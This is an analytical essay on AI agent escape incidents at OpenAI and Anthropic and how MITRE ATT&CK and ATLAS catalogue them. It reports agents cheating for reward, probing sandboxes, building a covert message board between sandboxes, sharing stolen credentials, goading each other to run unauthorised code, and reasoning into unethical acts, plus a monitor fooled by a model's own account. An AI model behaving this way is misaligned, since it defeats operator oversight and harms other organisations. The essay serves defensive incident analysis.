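OpenAI's evidence for this is fairly strong. Some agents earned rewards in training for cheating or for probing their surroundings, and both became more common as training went on. OpenAI explains that this is hard to stop because it trains on so many tasks that unstable infrastructure and small configuration errors will make some of them impossible to solve as intended. Developers also sometimes want an agent to find a shortcut, which makes it difficult to decide which shortcuts count as cheating.

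Anthropic found biased reasoning in training transcripts, but the rate did not rise during training, and the company could not identify a single root cause. This counts against the simple claim that training rewarded the fault. Adding more alignment exercises to training did reduce biased reasoning, so training can be part of the remedy even where it was not clearly the cause.

A developer who accepts the alignment view starts by removing tasks that reward bad behaviour and testing for that behaviour directly. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution, but it has now added one. Huang proposes training models to stop as Anthropic's research model did, although Anthropic's replays suggest that the model stopped partly by luck.

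Retraining is slow and the hardest of Huang's remedies to verify, so he ranks it last. Until retraining works, containment protects other people's systems, so it does more than treat a symptom.

But a fault in the model can also weaken a security control. When Anthropic later tested its monitors on the incidents, it found that one type, which reviews a model's reasoning after the run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it took the model's reasoning as evidence that everything was simulated. Anthropic's new monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably. A control that relies on the agent's account of events can repeat the agent's mistake, so an operator who holds the alignment view has a practical reason to keep some controls that don't depend on what the agent writes.

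### When one label is enough to stop looking

The four views are mostly compatible, since a single incident can involve a careless set-up, excessive access and a model that training has made too persistent. Problems arise when an organisation adopts one view and ignores the others.

Huang warns that anyone who treats OpenAI's incident as an infrastructure problem will patch the repository, "feel finished" and overlook the model's search for a way out. OpenAI had already done roughly that when it rebuilt the repository in early July, and its agents were soon online again. In its written account, Anthropic made the opposite mistake by taking its models' statements about a simulation at face value and mostly blaming the set-up.

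An operator about to start a test should probably do the operational checks first, because they take days and retraining takes much longer. That difference in speed is a reason to do them first, but it is little evidence about what causes escapes. Even after the operator seals the sandbox, the model may still attack whatever it can reach.

### What MITRE has added for agents

ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue for AI systems, has grown quickly. Zenity, an agent security firm, helped MITRE write the first 14 techniques and sub-techniques about agents. According to MITRE, the October 2025 release added "AI Agent Context Poisoning", which covers tampering with an agent's memory or conversation, and "Modify AI Agent Configuration".

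ATLAS gained more entries in 2026. Zenity contributed to one on attackers who misuse the connection to an AI service. It was inspired by a hidden program that received its orders through one of OpenAI's services. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to find the techniques that attackers depend on most. By May, one phase of MITRE's work with industry had produced more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, more than 10 new mitigations and more than 20 new case studies, according to *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026). MITRE now updates ATLAS every month.

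Most of these entries assume that an outsider attacks or misuses someone else's agent. MITRE's *AI Agent*, for example, covers adversaries who turn an agent on the victim's system into a tool for command and control. The ATLAS version of Escape to Host makes the same assumption. A copy of it at PromptRiskDB uses a researcher's demonstration of an attack on OpenClaw as its case study.

In an escape, the agent carries out the attack without orders from anyone outside. This also makes ATLAS's evidence grades hard to apply. MITRE gives the top grade only to techniques that a "threat actor" has used in a real incident, and people disagree about whether an agent acting unasked is a threat actor.

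### Whether the catalogues need new entries

Guru and colleagues mapped all 13,873 of their observations of malicious activity to existing ATT&CK categories. They still argue that ATT&CK is incomplete, because it has no identifiers for an AI that runs a whole kill chain by itself or decides in real time where to go next.

Their main example is the espionage group that used Claude Code in 2025. The group used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of users they rate as medium risk, but it received their maximum risk score because of how it had an agent chain the techniques together. Anthropic is discussing possible changes with MITRE.

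The perfect fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers selected accounts with enough detail to map to ATT&CK. They also argue for new identifiers, but a decision about where to go next is neither a reason for acting (a tactic) nor a way of doing something (a technique), and ATT&CK has no identifier for such decisions when humans make them. Noting in each campaign's record which steps a person approved might capture the difference better than adding a new technique.

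The Cloud Security Alliance has also proposed additions, such as movement from one agent to another through the trust between them. In the July attack, for example, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code at Hugging Face until another wrote "GO" on the message board. The second agent got the first to act without gaining a password or entering a new machine.

MITRE defines lateral movement in ATT&CK as entering and controlling remote systems, which does not cover agents influencing each other. MITRE's *Lateral Movement*, the ATLAS version, also includes gaining control of other "components" and mentions agents as valuable targets. An attacker who took over a company's agent by sending it messages would probably fall under that entry or under context poisoning. The remaining gap is narrow. It concerns agents that serve the same operator and influence each other with no outsider involved,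 as several hundred agents did in July.

### Testing ATT&CK on the message board

The message board is a good test because it was the strangest part of the OpenAI case. The closest match in ATT&CK is command and control, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of MITRE, describes as communication with systems the adversary controls inside a victim's network.

Two techniques listed by MITRE come close. In one, an intruder uses removable media, such as a USB stick, to pass commands between compromised computers on disconnected networks. The repository similarly carried messages between sandboxes that had no permitted connection. In the other, the intruder hides commands in normal-looking traffic that uses publish/subscribe protocols, in which programs post messages to a central service that passes them on to subscribers.

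The term "command and control" does not describe the message board that agents used in May. The agents had not compromised the sandboxes they wrote from, because OpenAI had put them there, and they asked each other for missing files but gave no orders. The term fits the new board in July much better. Agents there assigned work, shared stolen credentials and coordinated an attack on another company, and an analyst could reasonably classify all of that as command and control.

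So ATT&CK covers the board after agents began using it for an attack, but not when it first appeared. A new entry for unauthorised channels between workloads could fill that gap. Unlike an entry for decisions, it would describe something a defender can detect, such as an account that writes where it only needs to read. But it would not fit well in a catalogue of adversary behaviour, because many of the agents writing notes in May were only trying to finish an assigned task.

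### What happens before the first stage

A stage map begins with the first hostile act. For OpenAI that could be May 8, when an agent without internet access tried to misuse the repository to fetch some documents. The map would include that attempt, but it has no stage for OpenAI accidentally setting a task the agent could not complete, or for other agents having been rewarded for getting around similar obstacles.

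Tracking the overall rate of misconduct might not have given a warning either. In one of the training runs behind the July model, OpenAI found that unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level overall, while the more serious kind rose sharply. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and it is separately reviewing how it handles alignment incidents during training.

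Anthropic also had early signs and had published some of them. Claude Mythos Preview had searched for users' credentials through low-level access to running programs, which would count as credential access on a stage map. Claude Fable 5 had called price fixing unethical, then reasoned its way to doing it in a simulated business. No stage covers that kind of biased reasoning, which Anthropic later found in its hacking incidents too. Anthropic's checks before release still did not reveal how serious the problem was.

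Failed tasks and shortcuts are easier to recognize as warning signs after an intrusion. Agents fail tasks and take shortcuts constantly, and most of these incidents don't lead to an intrusion, so an alarm on each one would be useless. Nobody has published a figure for how often they do.

The kill chain sensibly starts with reconnaissance, because a company can rarely see what a human intruder did before he took an interest in it. An agent's operator can see much more, because it chose the task and the rewards and usually keeps the transcripts. An incident record could therefore start by stating whether the agent could have completed its task as intended, and whether training had rewarded earlier attempts to get around similar obstacles. At OpenAI, an agent already could not complete its task as intended on May 8, seven weeks before agents first took over the repository.
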